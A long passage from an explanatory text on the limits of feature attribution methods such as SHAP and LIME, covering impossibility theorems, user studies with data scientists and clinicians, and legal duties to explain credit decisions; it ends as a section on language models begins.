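| Patient B | 0.1 | 0 | rises 5 per unit |
| Patient D | 3.1 | 1.5 | falls 5 per unit |

The prediction for D is high because the dose is low and the marker is below 0. A doctor who took the positive attribution as a reason to raise the dose would lower the prediction.

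In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value measures how much the prediction would change without the feature. Sarpong and Commey come close to this reading when they describe a marginal Shapley value as the answer to how the prediction would change if we forced the feature to its baseline value. But the reading is wrong for Patient A. Replacing A's dose with random doses lowers the prediction by 3 on average, twice the dose's Shapley value, because it also removes the half of the interaction credited to the marker.

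### A theorem about reading attributions

Perhaps a cleverer rule for reading the numbers would avoid these mistakes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no rule can do so for every model. Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the attributions satisfy the efficiency axiom, so they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
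- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values under the marginal or baseline rule have both properties. Conditional Shapley values lack the second when features are correlated, since they can credit a feature the model never uses, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. It doesn't cover LIME either, because LIME isn't complete.

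Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's conclusion as a hypothesis test. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the prediction rises or falls with dose, for doses within 0.2 of the patient's own. The reader looks at the attributions and picks an answer by any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin. The test has two scores. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer on the rising model where the rule does worst, and sensitivity is the same for falling models. The theorem states that, for any rule:

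specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A reader who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin is right half the time when the prediction is rising and half the time when it is not, so the two rates add up to 1. Always answering "rising" also gives a total of 1, because the reader is always right in the first case and never in the second. Looking at the attributions is therefore not guaranteed to work better than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as a prediction that stays flat and one that changes.

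The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the background data must include at least one training example with a value outside the range the reader asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behavior inside this range doesn't determine its behavior outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition because they can follow one line near the case and another further away, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

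### How the proof works

The proof keeps the model fixed near the case being explained and changes it far away. Suppose a model depends only on dose, and the patient is on the standard dose of 0. By linearity the other features get an attribution of 0, and by completeness dose gets the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. We can therefore give dose any attribution we like by raising or lowering the predictions for patients on doses far from 0.

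Every model in this table predicts 0 at the standard dose and has a slope of 5 or −5 for doses between −0.2 and 0.2. On each side of that range, the prediction follows a straight line to the value shown for a dose of −1 or 1.

| Near the standard dose | Prediction at doses of −1 and 1 | Average prediction | Attribution of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Falls | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |
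| Rises | 2.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Falls | 2.5 | 1 | −1 |

A rule that answers "rising" when the attribution is 1 is right about the first model and wrong about the second. Because the reader has the same evidence about both models, any change that makes the rule more likely to be right about one makes it more likely to be wrong about the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that we can build such a pair for any two behaviours and any attribution.

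A gradient, the slope of the prediction at the case itself, doesn't have this problem. It is 5 in the rising models and −5 in the falling ones, whatever the models predict elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always show whether a model responds to a feature if the changes of interest are small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are. For larger changes, gradients can fail too.

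Bilodeau and colleagues quote a medical example of the kind of conclusion they warn against. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares survival between treatment groups. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either uses a criterion or drops it. But the inference can still fail. Suppose either of two criteria alone would raise the ratio by 0.1, and both together would leave it unchanged. Each criterion then changes the ratio by 0.1 if it is added first and by −0.1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.

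### Are ordinary models as bad as the worst case?

One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst models in a class, which training might never produce. A rule that fails on one contrived network could still work on nearly all real ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond first with a family of very simple models, a × xⁿ − x, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the prediction at x = 1 and find that the attribution and the slope have different signs in at least a quarter of the models.

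For example, let n be 2, and let x average 0 and x² average 0.6 in the background data. The attribution is then 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. This result depends on the background data. Bilodeau and colleagues state a condition only on the average of xⁿ, but x also has to average about 0. If x averaged 0.9 and x² averaged 0.85, the signs would differ only about 6% of the time.

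They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tables and three of them collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test cases. To get the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the predictions. They then tested whether the attributions could answer two questions:

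- **Recourse:** would raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it? Recourse means a change that would get someone a better outcome from the model.
- **Spurious features:** does the output respond strongly to the feature? This matters when a model should ignore something, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though they also failed in many cases. Every method performed near chance on images.

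The LIME results come from a favourable setup. Bilodeau and colleagues drew the samples from a narrow region around each case and used the raw feature values, unlike LIME's default settings for tables. The image test was hard for any method because each feature was a single pixel.

The recourse result for SHAP is also weaker evidence about unusual models than it seems. The rule in the experiment checked only whether the attribution exceeded a threshold. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is weight × (value − average), so its sign matches the slope only when the feature is above its average. Even for a linear model, then, a reader who used the sign alone would be right about half the time. Also considering the feature's value would improve on this for a linear model, but the theorem rules out a guarantee for flexible ones.

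### What a reader needs to know about the model

Günther and colleagues address the same problem by asking what we learn from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. Before seeing the explanation, we know what the model predicts for this case and perhaps what type of model it is, but many models fit that description. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these models to a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the set can fit random labels.

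Shapley values are provably not informative in this sense about decision trees in general, but they are informative about trees known to be shallow. Gradients aren't informative about differentiable functions in general, but they are if we know that the model's slopes and curvature are small. A developer can provide this knowledge by disclosing such properties, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

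Günther and colleagues go too far in calling explanations without such assurances "meaningless". Dose and marker together account for 3 of Patient A's 3.1 points, whether or not we know anything else about the model. But this alone doesn't tell us what the model would do if the dose changed, which is often what the reader wants to know.

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out how changing the dose affects the prediction, we can change the dose and look at the new prediction. For one feature, this amounts to drawing an ICE curve.

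It also takes far fewer predictions than computing SHAP values. The true answers in their experiments took 20 predictions per feature, or 200 for a table with ten features. The SHAP values used 500 coalitions and 100 background cases, or about 50,000 predictions per case on tabular data.

A grid of values can miss what happens between its points, but we can bound the error if we know how steep the model can be. Suppose the prediction changes by at most L per unit of the feature and the grid points are s apart. If two neighbouring points have the same prediction, predictions between them differ from that value by at most L × s ÷ 2. With a slope of at most 5 and a spacing of 0.1, the difference is at most 0.25.

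Testing several features at once is much harder, because the number of predictions needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output changes by at most 1 per unit change in input. Testing whether a 5% change in the pixels can shift the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms, takes about 20,000 predictions. They think other methods could need fewer predictions and still come with a guarantee.

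### Features that are irrelevant in logic

A separate critique comes from research on logic-based explanations. Such an explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction when they are held at the case's values, whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, so removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, report that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

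*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. We can picture it as an alarm with a switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly one sensor is off. In the case we want to explain, the switch and all three sensors are on, so the alarm is silent.

As long as all three sensors are on, the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off. No smaller set guarantees this result, and no other minimal set exists, so the switch is irrelevant.

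To calculate the Shapley value of the switch, we assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely. The table shows how the chance of an alarm changes when we learn that the switch is on.

| Sensors already known to be on | Chance before | Chance after | The switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, about 0.17. Each sensor's value is about −0.12, so the irrelevant switch has the largest absolute value.

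One objection is that the two methods use different notions of relevance. The Shapley calculation compares this case with the average case, and an alarm that is switched on is more likely to sound than one whose switch could be in either position. The value of 0.17 correctly reflects this, and its positive sign means that the switch counts towards an alarm. Huang and Marques-Silva reject the appeal to signs because the switch plays no part in either making the alarm sound or keeping it silent. That is true of this case, but it addresses their question about guarantees rather than the comparison with the average.

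The critique refutes the common reading that the feature with the largest Shapley value is the main reason for the outcome. An engineer who followed the ranking would inspect the switch first, although flipping it does not change the outcome. Turning off any one of the sensors would set off the alarm.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common such conflicts are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. The conflict is less common for single predictions, occurring for at most about 10% of all the inputs they checked. An irrelevant feature ranked first for fewer than 0.2% of inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that functions with these conflicts also exist for larger numbers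 of features, but its lower bounds do not show how often they arise in trained models.

The later paper *Towards trustable SHAP scores* attributes the problems entirely to the value functions that earlier researchers chose, not to Shapley's way of dividing the total. We could instead give a coalition a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Only coalitions that contain all three sensors would then have a value of 1, so each sensor would get 1/3 and the switch 0.

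This repair suits classifiers better than numerical predictions. Guaranteeing a prediction of exactly 3.1 for Patient A requires all three features, so age, dose and marker would each get 1/3, even though age contributes only 0.1 points. Checking a guarantee over every possible input can also be very slow. Huang and Marques-Silva expect their alternative, which lists all the minimal sets, to be hard to compute for complex models.

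### Claims about the world

Many people use attributions to draw conclusions about customers, patients or markets rather than about the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They found that 42% mistakenly treated the explanations as evidence about the data, for example by stating that a feature with a positive attribution has a positive impact on the outcome. Another 15% used ambiguous language. Leading journals and journals of the operations research society INFORMS published 73% of the 150 papers and 76% of those that clearly made the mistake, so their reviewers don't seem to have caught it more often than reviewers at other journals.

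Ragodos and colleagues tested this reading on 5,000 simulated loan applications with a known, linear approval rule. They trained a neural network that classified 86% of the test applications correctly, then compared SHAP and LIME explanations of its predictions with the true marginal effects (how much the approval score changes when a feature increases). SHAP did no better than random numbers at finding the signs of the effects or ranking them by size. LIME with its bins switched off did better, but still not well.

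In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the feature's distance from its average, which explains much of SHAP's failure. Ragodos and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each Shapley value by that distance, which gives the exact weight if the model is linear. In their simulation, this raised the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings from near 0 to about 0.6.

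The correction is less reliable for curved models. In the earlier example where the age term is 0.6 × age², Patient A's age has a Shapley value of −0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives −0.1, but the true slope is 0.6. The correction also can't help when the model has learned the wrong relationship. Ragodos and colleagues found that more accurate models gave better results, but a nearly perfect one still led to wrong signs for some features.

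Correlated features are part of the reason, because equally accurate models can use them differently. Caraker and colleagues simulated data in which one of two correlated features had an effect on the outcome 0.1 larger than the other's. The order of the two features' SHAP values still flipped between models 48% of the time with one version of Tree SHAP and 34% with another. A ranking from a single model is therefore poor evidence about which of two correlated causes is stronger.

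Even a correct statement that a feature is unimportant can have several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish these:

| Sense of "irrelevant" | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional | Changing the feature never changes the model's output |
| Marginal | The feature alone carries no information about the outcome |
| Conditional | The feature adds no information once we know the others |
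| Predictive | The best possible model does just as well without the feature |
| Causal | Changing the feature in the world doesn't change the outcome |

The hospital described earlier records each dose in both milligrams and millilitres. For a model that uses only milligrams, the millilitres column is irrelevant in the functional, conditional and predictive senses. But the column is still associated with the outcome if dose is, and giving a patient more millilitres will affect the outcome if the drug works.

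Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which some of these senses agree. If a feature was assigned at random, like the treatment in a randomised trial, it is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect, so we can reasonably read an association as causal. To infer a cause from an attribution, we would also have to show that the model learned the association correctly, and it is usually simpler to analyse the trial directly.

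The same distinctions matter for fairness. Demographic parity, a common standard, requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. A model that never uses the sex column can still fail this standard through proxies. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers can use attributions to form hypotheses about the world but have to test them by other means.

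### Using attributions for recourse

A rejected applicant may want to know which change would lead to acceptance. The sign of a Shapley value can give the wrong direction for such a change, as it does for patient D. It can also be hard for an attribution method both to give directions for change and to be stable.

Suppose a model predicts dose², and a patient needs a prediction of at least 0.5. A patient with a dose of 0.01 should go up to about 0.71, and one with a dose of −0.01 should go down to about −0.71. The Shapley value of dose is −0.33 for both patients, so it is stable but doesn't show which direction to change the dose. The slope has opposite signs for the two patients, but it is 0 at a dose of exactly 0, where a large enough move in either direction would work.

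Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved a general result of this kind. As Bilodeau and colleagues summarise it, attribution methods that vary continuously with the input can fail to provide recourse where the right direction of change switches. A developer who wants explanations that never change abruptly must therefore accept that some will give no useful direction.

A safer approach is to propose a specific change to one or more features and run the model on the complete new input. The result shows what this version of the model predicts for those entries. It doesn't show whether the applicant can make the change, whether other entries would change with it, or whether the applicant would then be more likely to repay the loan.

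### Common readings

The table assumes exact Shapley values under the marginal rule, unless it names another method.

| Reading | Supported? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| "These shares add up to the gap between this prediction and the average." | Yes | This follows from efficiency. The reader needs to know the background data. |
| "With a dose of 0.8, the model would predict 4.1 for Patient A." | Yes | An ICE curve or a direct query gives the answer. |
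| "The value isn't 0, so the model uses this feature." | Yes | An unused feature always gets 0 under the marginal rule. |
| "The LIME weight is positive, so a small increase would raise the prediction." | Under conditions | The neighbourhood must be small, the features unbinned and the surrogate a good fit. |
| "This feature contributed more than that one." | Under conditions | The difference must be larger than the variation between runs. It may not survive retraining. |
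| "This change would get the applicant accepted." | Under conditions | Someone must run the same model on the complete changed input. |
| "This feature affects the outcome in the world." | Under conditions | It needs separate causal evidence, such as a randomised trial. |
| "The value is 0, so changing the feature would do nothing." | No | Patient B's dose is a counterexample. |
| "The value is positive, so a higher value of the feature would raise the prediction." | No | Patient D's dose is a counterexample. |
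| "Without this feature, the prediction would be lower by its value." | No | Removing Patient A's dose lowers the prediction by 3, not 1.5. |
| "The feature with the largest value is the one that guarantees the outcome." | No | The alarm switch has the largest value and guarantees nothing. |
| "Sex has a value of 0, so the model treats men and women alike." | No | Other features can stand in for sex. |

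## Giving explanations to people who must act on them

A stable and faithful explanation still has to help the person who reads it. The first experiments with LIME suggested that even people with no training in machine learning could use local explanations to make better decisions. Later experiments had more mixed results.

### Early successes with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that distinguished Christian texts from atheist ones. The first was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The second was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. They then tested both on 1,638 web pages that were in neither classifier's training data.

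| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier. The workers compared the two classifiers' explanations of up to six words for each of six documents, and most chose the cleaned classifier. They did best when the explanations came from LIME and an algorithm had picked documents that covered many of the important words. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers, but all of them saw some kind of explanation, so we don't know how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone.

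Crowd workers could also repair the original classifier. They looked at explanations for ten documents and marked the words that shouldn't matter. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of work in total, about 200 words had been removed and accuracy on the web pages had risen.

For a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier. In its 20 training photographs, all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, labelling a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

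| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the design made the flaw easy to find. The researchers had planted a flaw that anyone could see and that image patches show well. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, since 12 students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. Asking the same questions twice may have suggested to the others that something was wrong. Nobody planted the flaw in the newsgroup data, but it was just as visible, because any reader can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

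### Looking for a flaw nobody has mentioned

An engineer who checks a new model usually doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). About half of their 200 participants had trained a model before. Participants used a five-point scale to rate whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other.

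The study compared a control condition, which showed only predictions, with three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a feature attribution method that averages a network's slopes over noisy copies of an image
- concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has specified, such as stripes
- a ranking of the training examples that most influenced the prediction

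None of the three methods helped participants who had not been warned to look for something. Among those who had been warned, concept activation helped only when the signal was visible, and the attributions did not help.

Adebayo and colleagues did not give participants LIME or SHAP explanations, so the result is only indirect evidence about those methods. But one difficulty they describe applies to any local explanation. Suppose a network detects arthritis from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Its explanations can highlight the tag only in X-rays that have one, so an engineer who looks only at untagged images may notice nothing odd. Adebayo and colleagues recommend explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with it, but this requires the engineer to suspect the signal first. They also found attributions that pointed to a spurious signal the model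 didn't rely on.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explainer detect unknown spurious correlations, and its subtitle includes the claim that some "may be effective". This is consistent with the results with people, because a computed score can pick up traces of a flaw that a person looking at a heatmap would miss.

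### Predicting what the model will do

Many studies measure understanding by asking people to predict a model's output for a new case, a task called forward simulation. Two studies from 2026 used this task and got rather different results.

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 335 people online, after a comprehension test had screened out another 165. The models classified wines, types of forest or people's incomes from five features, and the explanations came from LIME or SHAP. One group saw signed attributions, another saw only the positive scores, and a third saw no explanations. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with explanations and 18 without.

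People who saw signed attributions predicted the output significantly better than those who saw no explanations, but they may not have learned much about the model. In interviews with 20 students before the main study, everyone who saw signed attributions added up the bars for each label and chose the label with the larger total. The online participants' answers fitted this strategy too.

Shapley values sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so a reader who knows the average can recover Patient A's prediction by adding up the bars, without knowing what the dose does. This skill is of little use in practice, because people normally see the prediction next to its explanation.

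The tests without explanations are better evidence of learning. People who had practised with explanations still did better than those who had never seen any, although the size and significance of the differences varied between datasets. When only positive scores were shown, 22% to 35% of sessions best fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 university graduates wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak in one short stretch of the curve meant class A, and a valley meant class B. A heatmap marked that stretch but did not show which class the curve belonged to, so participants had to work out for themselves what to look for there. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

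The researchers made some heatmaps less correct by shifting them sideways. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. At 70% overlap, people did barely better than guessing, and nobody in the last two groups got more than 75% right. Fully correct heatmaps helped only some people, while others stayed near 50%. Perfect scores may have been impossible, because random fluctuations sometimes hid the peak or valley. The AI and its explanations were artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to LIME or SHAP.

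The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a signed attribution nearly reveals the model's output, while a heatmap shows only where to look. Both are common forms of explanation, so a claim that explanations help people predict a model's output needs to specify what the explanations showed.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. The ratings were related to participants' accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Asking readers whether they understood an explanation is therefore a poor check when the explanation is wrong.

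*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem with explanations that are easy to read, such as feature importance. People judged their own understanding accurately on questions the explanation covered, but they also made inferences about things it didn't cover and were overconfident about them.

Showing more than one case may help. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, found that SHAP explanations were harder to understand for cases close to the boundary between two classes. People predicted the model's output better after also seeing explanations of misclassified cases and of counterfactual cases, which are altered so that the prediction changes. The improvement was greatest with LIME. For Patient A, a useful second case would be the same patient with a marker below 0, for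 whom the prediction falls as the dose rises.

### Data scientists

Training in machine learning doesn't prevent misreadings. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore Titanic passenger data with SHAP. The novices built their understanding around the SHAP plots and rarely checked it in other ways. One novice recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, while another correctly concluded that women were.

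The experts, by contrast, used SHAP mainly to confirm ideas they already had, and many ignored it because they couldn't tell how it calculated its values. One had read the tutorial but still wasn't sure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, although revealing such oddities is one of the main reasons to use it, and only two experts recognised the actual source.

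Novices averaged 80.9% on ten multiple-choice questions about the model, and experts averaged 74.2%. Because so few people took part, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the difference is no evidence that novices read SHAP better. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

In *Position*, a paper calling for explainability research to put foundations before new methods, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They found the same mixture of enthusiasm and uncertainty. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 70.6%, but respondents named 16 different techniques for it.

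| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 35.3% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
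| Had difficulty explaining the results to end users | 44.1% |
| Said the explanations helped significantly | 44.1% |
| Said the explanations helped moderately | 32.4% |

The benefits in the last two rows are respondents' own impressions. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Most respondents (70.6%) were academics, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals.

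The most common check on an explanation, comparing it with expert knowledge, can also mislead. If a model has learned something wrong, a faithful explanation of it should look wrong to an expert. An expert who rejects odd-looking explanations would then discard the ones that reveal a fault in the model.

The researchers also surveyed nine people who used only models simple enough to understand directly, and seven said the explanations helped significantly. The group was very small, but its members could read the models themselves, so they didn't have to wonder whether an explanation matched the model.

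### Clinicians

Doctors often like attributions, but there is much less evidence that attributions improve their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attributions tended to improve clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Several studies did find that clinicians made better decisions with other kinds of explanation, based on similar cases or medical concepts.

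In one study from the review, 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation added only 0.8 points to the 5.2 gained from the prediction, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance in a group of this size.

Ud Din and colleagues consider the research in this area fragile. They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, because the views of one or two people can decide the outcome. They also excluded 90 papers at the final stage because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations.

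Much of the favourable evidence consists of ratings. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a survey of 12 cardiologists who read reports on heartbeats that a language model wrote from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. But higher trust is an improvement only if the prediction is right. A more useful test would include wrong predictions and count how often the explanation led a cardiologist to reject them.

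Interviews help to explain the high ratings. The cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP's coloured bars, which gave them a quick overview, and many said that the explanations matched their clinical experience. One would have expected a blood marker of heart failure to matter most, and SHAP ranked it first. This agreement is reassuring about the model if the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

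Some of these clinicians found the axes and units unclear, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A short explanation cleared this up. They also asked for normal ranges next to the values, which was sensible because readers can otherwise easily miss what comparison a Shapley value is based on. A doctor may assume that a positive Shapley value for blood pressure means the pressure is above the healthy range, but the calculation compares the patient with the average patient in the background data.

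### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons. *Explainable AI in Finance*, a guide from the software vendor WitnessAI, notes that it isn't enough to say the applicant failed to reach the required score. Lenders that use complex models have the same duty.

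Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender with a scoring system may select the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. It may instead compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

For a scoring model that is a simple sum, these shortfalls are exactly the negative Shapley values under the marginal rule, with the chosen group as background data. For example, the earlier bank scores applicants by income minus twice their debt and refuses someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 20. Suppose those who narrowly passed have an average income of 50 and an average debt of 14.

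| Compared with | Average income | Average debt | Income gets | Debt gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 12 | 0 | −16 |
| Applicants who narrowly passed | 50 | 14 | −10 | −12 |

The first comparison gives debt as the only reason, while the second adds income. The interpretation allows either comparison, so two lenders with identical models could send the same applicant different reasons.

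An attribution can therefore supply much of what a US notice requires, but the stated reasons have to describe factors that the lender actually considered. A notice based on conditional Shapley values could name a factor that the model never uses, so the marginal rule is safer. Stability also matters. According to the interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, so a notice shows only the top of the ranking, which changed completely between two runs for the German Credit applicant.

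A notice that meets the rule can still be of little use to the applicant. The interpretation doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough.

European law comes closer to requiring that. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

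The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. An attribution doesn't contain this information, as Patients B and D show. An ICE curve shows it for a single feature, and for several features the company can run the model on the changed data.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems the right to ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An attribution covers only part of that explanation. If a bank clerk reviews the score, or a separate rule excludes recent bankrupts, the Shapley values of the score cannot show what the clerk or the rule contributed, so the bank has to explain those steps separately.

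### Whether current methods can satisfy financial rules

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Position*, a 2026 paper on financial regulation, that current explanation methods cannot meet the legal requirements for financial systems built on large language models. They examined six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Two of their main reasons are that the computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each additional token, which makes them infeasible for long texts, and that LIME's rankings can change when someone runs it again on the same input. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either much better methods or limits on where firms may use such models.

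The argument about computing time is the weaker of the two. Regulation B requires accurate reasons, not exact Shapley values, and good estimates need far fewer model evaluations than the full calculation. The argument also doesn't apply to the ordinary scoring models commonly associated with credit decisions, because exact Shapley values can be calculated quickly for linear models and for trees whose outputs are added together.

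Instability is a more serious problem, and it affects small models too. If more samples don't settle the ranking of reasons, the lender has no sound basis for choosing between those that are nearly tied. Regulators could ask lenders to report how much their reasons vary between runs.

Others in finance see the methods as imperfect but usable. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported in 2025 that firms already use such tools for risk assessment, investment decisions and regulatory requirements. It recommends global standards for measuring the quality of explanations, along with training for the people who use them. But using a tool for compliance doesn't prove that the result is lawful, and the call for standards suggests that there is no agreement yet on what makes an explanation good enough.

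A second response is to relax the requirement. According to Meta Intelligence, a consultancy, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements warns that SHAP and LIME are fundamentally limited in precision and stability, and that regulators may have to accept some trade-off between explainability and model performance. Guo and colleagues also consider proposals to regulate outcomes instead of explanations. A regulator could, for example, test whether a lender refuses similar applicants at different rates. This would help detect discrimination, but it wouldn't tell rejected applicants why they were refused.

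Lenders can also avoid much of the problem by choosing a model whose reasons they can read directly. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and concluded that firms have to weigh regulation, budgets and response time as well as accuracy. When a loan decision can wait a few seconds, response time is a poor reason to accept an unstable explanation, since repeating the calculation usually takes little compute. A system that has to approve a card payment almost instantly has less time for repeated runs, so a simpler model may be the better choice.

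## Applying the methods to large language models

A large language model has billions of parameters and writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its input, the prompt, often includes a context, such as a set of news articles, that the model should use in its answer. We can treat parts of the prompt as features, remove some of them and see how the answer changes, as LIME does with a text classifier. Because a language model outputs text instead of a number, we also have to choose how to measure that change. One explanation can take thousands of queries, and queries to a large model cost money.

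### Choosing the units

Tokens, the units the model reads, rarely make good features. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for a short program that deals with vowels. Scores for single tokens spread the credit over many fragments. Separate scores for the task, the rule on letter case and the definition of a vowel are easier to use, because a programmer can see at once if the model may have ignored one of them.

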